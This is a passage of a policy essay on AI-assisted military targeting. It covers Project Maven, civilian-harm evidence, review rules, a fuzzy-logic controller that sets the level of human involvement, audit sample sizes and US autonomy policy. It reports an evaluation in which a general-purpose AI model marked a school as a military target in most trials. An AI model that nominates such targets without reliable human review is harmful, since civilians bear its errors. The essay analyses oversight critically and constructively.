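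Shabibi's more modest claim, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia, is justified, but the figures don't show that it increased harm either. Maven might have prevented some deaths in a campaign that looser rules were making more dangerous. It might also have added to the harm by finding more targets, since each additional strike brings some risk even if staff review it as carefully as before. The data do not separate deliberate from dynamic strikes, so they cannot show whether either kind received less review.

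Palantir, which took over much of the Maven work after Google withdrew in 2018, replied that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. The reply quoted in Bot Mutiny contains no figures, and the article includes no response from the Pentagon.

### The claim that AI makes strikes more accurate

Supporters of the software have a plausible case that it could reduce civilian harm. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* suggests that AI could make target vetting faster and more accurate, and describes a Palantir demonstration of software that combines several sources. For *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) reviewed thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to find how civilians came to be harmed. In one incident the paper describes, a pilot matched information about a threat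 to the wrong place and hit civilians and friendly troops. Software that compared the reported position with the aimpoint might catch such an error in time.

The magazine's demonstration and the catalogue of past mistakes describe what AI could do, but neither measures whether fielded systems have reduced harm. "Accurate" also has several meanings. The bombs in Mosul and Kabul were accurate because they hit their aimpoints, and a detector is accurate if it labels vehicles correctly, but neither kind of accuracy accounts for who is in the vehicle or standing next to it.

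*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts from Manson's book that during the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat lost an arm, and his two friends died. He told NPR that they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software found a real vehicle, but nobody established who was in it.

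The public performance figures are old or come from different systems. According to Bot Mutiny, Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* quotes the same 30% figure. Nothing shows that these figures apply to Somalia, where developers had thousands of hours of drone footage for training. Models have also improved greatly since.

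In November 2026, the evaluation company Vals published a test in which it gave current general-purpose models public satellite images of Minab and asked them to mark military targets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more often than any other model, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Anthropic called the results unacceptable. The test did not involve Maven or its data, and asking for targets, sometimes exactly three, may push a model to choose something. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a capable model will notice a wall between a school and a base.

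Critics of the software also make weak comparisons. Dorsey and Moffett, writing in Articles of War, cite about 1,700 reported civilian deaths in the Iran war to challenge the claim that AI brings precision. A total that large is reason to doubt sweeping promises, but nobody can tell whether the software made individual strikes better or worse unless they know how many civilians the same campaign would have killed without AI.

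The military may not have the records to settle the matter. In February 2024, US air strikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that a senior US official later boasted that AI had helped identify targets for the strikes, but that Central Command "did not know" whether it had. Inside Story's review of Manson's book concludes that the people who built Maven mainly wanted to save soldiers' lives and paid little attention to civilian casualties.

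A command could test the claim by running the software on past strikes whose outcomes investigators have since checked on the ground. The useful measures would be how many mistaken strikes the software flagged, how many sound ones it would have stopped, and whether it did better than analysts given the same evidence and the same eight minutes.

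## Setting rules that preserve review at higher speed

A command that does not know whether its software prevents more mistakes than it causes still has to decide how people will check the nominations. Computers can do some of the checks at least as well as people. Other checks go faster only if more people share the target folders, and some cannot be sped up.

### What software and extra staff can speed up

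| Safeguard | Software can do | More staff can speed up | Neither can shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-strike and restricted lists | The whole comparison, after every edit | Resolving records that contradict each other | Nothing, if the lists are right |
| Target development | Searching reports, drafting location and description | Establishing function and expected effect, across many folders | Watching a site whose use is unclear |
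| Vetting | Finding gaps and contradictions | The agencies' reading, if trained specialists exist | A specialist's thinking on a hard case |
| Validation | Comparing the target type with the commander's guidance | Clear cases, if more officers hold the authority | Deciding whether a doubtful target is lawful and worth striking |
| Coordination board | Spotting two plans for one target | Settling disputes beforehand | Discussion among the few people who can change the plan |
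| Collateral damage estimate | A first calculation for each weapon | Checks by certified staff | Learning when people come and go |
| Legal review | Retrieving evidence and showing its age | Clear cases | Weighing harm against advantage in unclear ones |
| Assessment after the strike | Comparing images from before and after | Interviews and site visits | Waiting until investigators can reach the site |

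Software can safely compare targets with the no-strike list because a person can clear a mistaken match in a few minutes, and a tired officer would miss more matches than a computer. Using software to judge a building's function is less safe because a wrong answer can sound as plausible as a right one, so nothing prompts anyone to check it.

Some targeting experts want more automated checks of this safe kind. One suggestion in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, is to compare targets with public sites such as Google Maps and send any anomaly to a person. A target marked as a school on a public map would then get human review, but the lack of a label would not prove that a site isn't civilian.

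Extra staff let a headquarters review more targets at once but rarely shorten the review of any one target. Hiring therefore helps with a long list of depots but does little for a launcher that will be gone in 20 minutes.

Suppose that a two-hour review includes 30 minutes of mechanical checks, an hour of searching and reading, and 30 minutes of weighing the answer. Software that does all the mechanical checks and halves the searching and reading cuts the review to an hour, so ten reviewers on duty at all hours could handle 240 targets a day instead of 120. If the software did everything except the weighing, they could handle 480. To handle more, the headquarters would have to add reviewers or give them less time to weigh each answer.

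### Rules for individual targets

Whoever sends a target through the fast process should record why, with an estimate of how long the target will stay vulnerable. Each entry takes about a minute, which adds up to five hours of staff time across 300 strikes. If an officer wrote "about to move" for 50 targets in a month and 35 of them were buildings, an auditor can start with those 35 entries. The rule will fail if staff only have to pick "fleeting" from a menu, so the entry needs a sentence in the officer's own words.

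According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders in September 2026 to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone equipment. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. That makes sense for defensive equipment, because a slow office can leave troops exposed. But if a command applied the same rule to targets, refusing one would take more effort than approving it. Recording a reason for both decisions would remove that pressure to approve.

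Each target record should also have an expiry date, counted from the last time a person checked the target's function. After that date, the target would go back to the candidate list until someone checked it again. A command with 10,000 fixed sites might allow 90 days for the 2,000 in towns and a year for the rest. At half an hour a check, that would take 8,000 hours a year, the work of four or five analysts. Any such period is arbitrary, since a site can change the day after a check, and if a war began during a backlog, many valid targets would be off the list. Hurried analysts may also renew records without checking the sites. Requiring them to enter the date and source of the image they used would make this easier to catch.

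An expiry date does little good if commanders can ignore it, as they reportedly ignored the warnings about old Iranian records. Software could block the assignment of a weapon to any target with an unresolved warning about old data until a named person had compared the record with a recent image. A senior officer could override the block by signing a written reason, but only for one target at a time.

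The override answers most of the objection commanders will raise, that a program should not stop them from acting and that a fault in it could block hundreds of valid targets on the first morning of a war. At three minutes a signature, an officer can clear 20 urgent targets in an hour. Signing for 500 would take 25 hours, about as long as ten reviewers would need to check them properly. A block also gives planners a motive to suppress warnings, so whoever sets the sensitivity of the warnings should not work for the planners.

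Fixed sites should get a minimum review under both deliberate and dynamic targeting, because most of them can wait. Staff should define that minimum in tasks rather than minutes, since a reviewer can leave a folder open for 30 minutes without reading it. A reasonable minimum requires a person to look at an image less than 30 days old, write down the site's function and the evidence for it, check who uses the adjoining buildings, and confirm that losing the site would still matter to the enemy.

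The hard cases are fixed sites with a temporary target inside, such as the Minab site, where the United States reportedly believed an Iranian commander was present. If the minimum review takes half an hour, it can often be finished while the target is still there, and the single-target override covers the remaining cases. An attacker planning a surprise opening would have to finish thousands of these reviews beforehand, which is a real burden, but the work would be done in peacetime.

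### Rules for the flow of nominations

A command can also limit how many nominations go forward. If reviewers have H hours a day, a proper review takes h hours, and u is the share of their time they can spend without a long queue forming, the ceiling is

N = u × H ÷ h.

With 240 hours of review time a day, two-hour reviews and u at 85%, the ceiling is 102 targets a day. Easy targets, such as tanks in open fields, use less of that time. A ceiling like this would quantify Human Rights Watch's demand that the speed and scale of military AI stay within its users' cognitive capacities.

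Because the enemy decides how many launchers to send out, the ceiling should exempt targets that are firing or about to fire, and it should limit what goes forward for approval rather than what the sensors detect. Other targets above the ceiling can wait in order of priority. A commander can also raise the ceiling simply by declaring that a review takes one hour. To prevent this, the command could plant errors in sample folders and set h to the time reviewers need to catch, say, 80% of them.

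Records should separate what a machine contributed from what a person did. The Pentagon already does something similar for code. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified input. A person must approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety, and teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used.

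If targets had similar records, staff who learned that one version of a model confused bakeries with workshops could pull every nomination it had contributed to. They could also compare the error rates of machine and human nominations. But most folders will soon combine human and machine work, so a single "AI" label would apply to nearly all of them. Marking each field with its source is more useful, because a reviewer can see that an analyst measured the coordinates and software drafted the description of the target's function. An "AI" label may also sway reviewers, as the description "extensively tested" swayed the West Point cadets, so it should come with the version's measured error rate.

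### A controller that adjusts human involvement

Fixed rules treat all targets of the same type alike. In 2022, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College proposed a more flexible system in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*. They expect a major war to produce thousands of targets a day and to shift work from deliberate to dynamic targeting, because vehicles move in the 24 to 96 hours after planners note their positions. If analysts had to re-inspect every detection, the targets would wait in a queue.

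The controller designed by Lowrance and colleagues takes two inputs for each target: the model's confidence in its detection and the commander's risk tolerance, which the commander sets on a dial. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two categories. Nine if-then rules link each combination of categories to a level of human involvement. Lowrance and colleagues call for maximum involvement when both inputs are low, moderate involvement when both are moderate, and minimum involvement when both are high. A symmetrical set of rules would look like this.

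| | Low risk tolerance | Moderate risk tolerance | High risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low confidence** | Maximum | Maximum | Moderate |
| **Moderate confidence** | Maximum | Moderate | Minimum |
| **High confidence** | Moderate | Minimum | Minimum |

In their worked case, the model's confidence is 66 out of 100 and the commander's tolerance is 33. A confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high, and a tolerance of 33 as half low and half moderate. Four rules therefore apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The controller scores minimum involvement as 0, moderate as 0.5 and maximum as 1. With the symmetrical rules, the result is

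0.25 × (0.5 + 0 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.5.

A result below 0.25 means minimum involvement and one above 0.75 means maximum, so this target gets moderate involvement.

Under maximum involvement, a person verifies the software's output at every step. Under minimum involvement, software handles every step but the last, in which an officer validates the target and authorises the attack. Moderate involvement works much like minimum involvement, except that a person inspects the output if the model's confidence or the assessment of collateral risk fails a strict threshold. Lowrance and colleagues reserve the last step for a person at every level.

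The design helps by making the commander's choice about risk, which might otherwise go unstated, an explicit setting that an auditor can read afterwards. The commander can also lower the setting in a city and raise it when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops.

### When the model is confidently wrong

The trouble is that the controller relies on the model to report its own doubts. Suppose that an aid agency's drilling rig, with its mast folded along the back of a lorry, drives through a district in winter. The classifier knows launchers, tanks and howitzers, and learned them from summer images. It gives the rig raw scores of 6, 2 and 1. A function called softmax then turns each raw score z into a share of the total:

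p = e^z ÷ (sum of e^z over all the classes).

For "launcher" this gives 403 ÷ 414, or about 98%. The shares always add up to 100%, so a classifier with no "none of these" category has to divide that total among its existing categories, even for an unfamiliar object. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers are likely to make mistakes on inputs unlike their training data, and give the example of a model trained in summer and used in winter.

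A confidence of 98 counts as fully high. If the commander's tolerance is 66, the controller's result is 0 and nobody looks at the rig before the final step. If the commander sets the tolerance to its minimum, the result is 0.5, which means moderate involvement, but a score of 98 would pass almost any strict threshold. Under the symmetrical rules, then, no tolerance setting makes a person check the identification before the final step. A genuine launcher seen through haze, with a confidence of 40, gets more scrutiny than the rig. A designer could make the high-confidence, low-tolerance rule call for maximum involvement, but a cautious commander's analysts would then re-inspect every detection and the queue would return.

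Lowrance and colleagues regard the officer who gives final approval as the failsafe. This officer sees the targeting information and the software's recommendations, and people often defer to wrong advice that they can't easily check. To keep final approval from becoming a bottleneck, Lowrance and colleagues would let more officers approve attacks and let busy cells pass targets to other cells. That adds capacity, but the officer who receives a target may know nothing about the district it is in.

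Analysts can check whether the model's confidence scores are still reliable by re-inspecting a small random sample of high-confidence detections. Suppose the model makes 700 such detections a day and 2% of them are wrong. After heavy snow, 15% are wrong but the scores stay high, so the controller notices no difference. Analysts who re-inspected a random 35 each day would expect to find fewer than one error on a normal day and about five after the snow. They could then lower the confidence figure that the controller uses until developers had retrained the model. Lowrance and colleagues already want analysts to search some raw imagery without cues from the software, though mainly to find targets it missed.

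They also designed the controller to accept more inputs. A measure of how far an image differs from the training data would help with the drilling rig. The age of the record and any open warning would help with a site like the school in Minab, where the model could have correctly identified a building.

Nobody had tested the controller with a targeting staff when the proposal was published, and the proposal lists experiments as future work. It also suggests that AI could learn how much human involvement to require, with rewards or penalties based on whether people had to correct its past decisions. That could make the weakness worse, because if tired reviewers stopped correcting errors, the system would learn to require less human involvement.

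### How large an audit has to be

Daily re-inspection would catch a sudden drop in accuracy, but a command also needs to know roughly how many wrong targets are on its list. To estimate this, it can have analysts redevelop a random sample of targets using only the coordinates, without seeing the old folders. This is a more demanding check than rereading the folders, since a second reader may repeat the first reader's mistake.

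Suppose analysts redevelop 60 targets and find no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of finding none would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. An auditor who accepts a one-in-20 risk of being misled can rule out a rate above about 5%, but not a rate of 3% or 4%. A 5% error rate on a list of 10,000 targets would mean 500 errors.

To rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 300 targets with no errors, because 0.99ⁿ falls below 5% when n is about 300. If n targets contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ n. If each redevelopment takes eight hours, 60 targets take 480 hours and 300 take 2,400, or ten days with ten reviewers on duty around the clock. A wartime headquarters could not stop for that, but it could redevelop ten targets a day for a month, using a third of its reviewing time. It would be far better to do most of this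 in peacetime.

If analysts find one wrong target among the 60, the true error rate could be nearly 8%. The auditors also miss errors. If they catch only 80% of them, finding none in a sample of 60 is consistent with a true rate of about 6%.

An average can also hide errors among the targets that matter most. If 5% of the list consists of buildings with both civilian and military uses, a random sample of 60 will include about three of them, too few to judge that group. The command should sample those buildings separately, and machine nominations too. The results apply only to the list as it stood when sampled, before any change of threshold or model.

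### The US directive on autonomy in weapons

None of these rules appears in *DoDD 3000.09*, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

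On a plain reading, this leaves out a program that recommends targets to people in a headquarters, who then assign a separate weapon. A lawyer could argue that software that sends coordinates straight to a missile battery is part of a weapon system. Senator Joni Ernst made a similar point at a hearing in May 2026, when she said the Pentagon was joining AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions at a pace the directive was not designed for, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The Pentagon had asked to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in a year.

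Even if the directive covered decision-support software, it might change little. The deputy defense secretary can waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", and a spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it (Breaking Defense, 2023). Cyber capabilities are exempt, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A review before fielding also cannot show whether tired officers will read target folders once the software is in use.

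The Pentagon is meant to be rewriting the directive. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, told Ernst that it "absolutely needs updating", partly because of the threat and partly because of lessons from Iran. The president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, giving the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and requiring a review every year after that. No new directive seems to have been publicly announced by early December. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

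The Joint Staff also updated its targeting doctrine in September 2024 and again in April 2026, but the public can still read only the 2018 edition. According to NDTV, Bloomberg journalists who saw the latest edition found a new chapter on the future of targeting, which describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If a command applied that to nominations, review by exception would become the normal method. But the edition also includes a caution against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix states that automation does not replace human thinking.

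### The civilian harm programme

The April edition also includes new material on reducing civilian harm, but by then the Pentagon had far fewer people to apply it. Its civilian harm programme once had about 200 staff, roughly 30 of them at a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, to improve planning before attacks and assess harm afterwards. Former personnel told ProPublica, in a report relayed by Straight Arrow News, that the administration had eliminated around 90% of the programme and left most commands with at most one adviser. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though officials refilled a handful of the posts for the war with Iran.

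At the reported rate of about 340 strikes a day, one adviser working 12 hours would have about two minutes for each target, and ten advisers would have 21 minutes. Even the old team could have studied only some targets closely, so its value would have depended on choosing the right ones, such as buildings in towns with old records.

### The Washington hearing and the call for a halt

On 16 September 2026, the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, the Institute for Innovative Governance, the Carnegie Endowment, Human Rights Watch and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None of them represented the Pentagon, so the hearing tested the critics' case less than it might have. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move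 faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported the witnesses' view that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. That is the main reason for rules on what a reviewer must do, since a careless approval can satisfy a rule that requires only a signature.

The campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty provision on weapons reviews, calls on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, published by the group, calls for rules that would keep AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. It also calls for states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results, and for people to have a right to keep their personal data out of such systems. Human Rights Watch supports a similar moratorium.

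A halt would address the large number of nominations at its source. It appears to allow the safest uses of software, because software that checks a target against a no-strike list does not recommend anything. The phrase "primary basis" would be hard to apply to a folder that combines a model's detection with an intercepted call and a patrol report. Nobody could check whether a force had complied without records that separate machine from human contributions. The data right would also be of little use to someone in a besieged town, although states could enforce it against the companies that hold the data.

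Supporters of the software say it could spare civilians. Article 36 argues that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm people have actually suffered, and that the pattern so far is more attacks with little human evaluation. The public evidence does not show how much of that harm came from the software, so the argument is stronger as a reason to put the burden of proof on supporters than as a claim about what caused the harm. A government that wants to keep the software could help meet that burden by publishing error rates.

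### The military's objections

The Pentagon's standard reply is that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This answers the charge that the software fires weapons, but not how long the person spent on the review or what they could see, which an expiry date or a minimum review would govern.

The stronger objection is that review takes too long. The April doctrine says that future warfare and adversaries' own AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Michael wants mine-seeking drones for the Strait of Hormuz and interceptors that can hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. No review board can work in 90 seconds, and a rule that required one would be worthless. But these systems defend against mines and missiles. They give no reason to hurry a strike on a warehouse, and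 the minimum review and the stale-data block apply mainly to buildings.

Officers also have good reason to dislike rules that accumulate. The counter-drone memo bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless something material has changed. Targeting staffs could do the same and drop the repeated checks that slowed strikes on Islamic State. A command that removed three duplicate reviews could add a proper check of recent imagery and still work faster than before.

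A last objection is that enemies will ignore any such rules. Some probably will, but most of these rules also protect the force's own interests, since a missile fired at a school or a decoy cannot be used against a launcher. The objection is strongest against the ceiling on nominations, because a force could lose real opportunities while targets waited.

Since the hearing, the Pentagon has mostly moved towards faster fielding. On 23 September, Democratic lawmakers complained to defense officials that the department had put adoption ahead of governance (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*). A week later, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 (The National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). The Army then ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery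 and reconnaissance systems by the 2028 fiscal year. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders had set their first deadlines. The command is still a proposal, and its commander would need Senate confirmation, when senators could ask how its staff will review the targets that software nominates.
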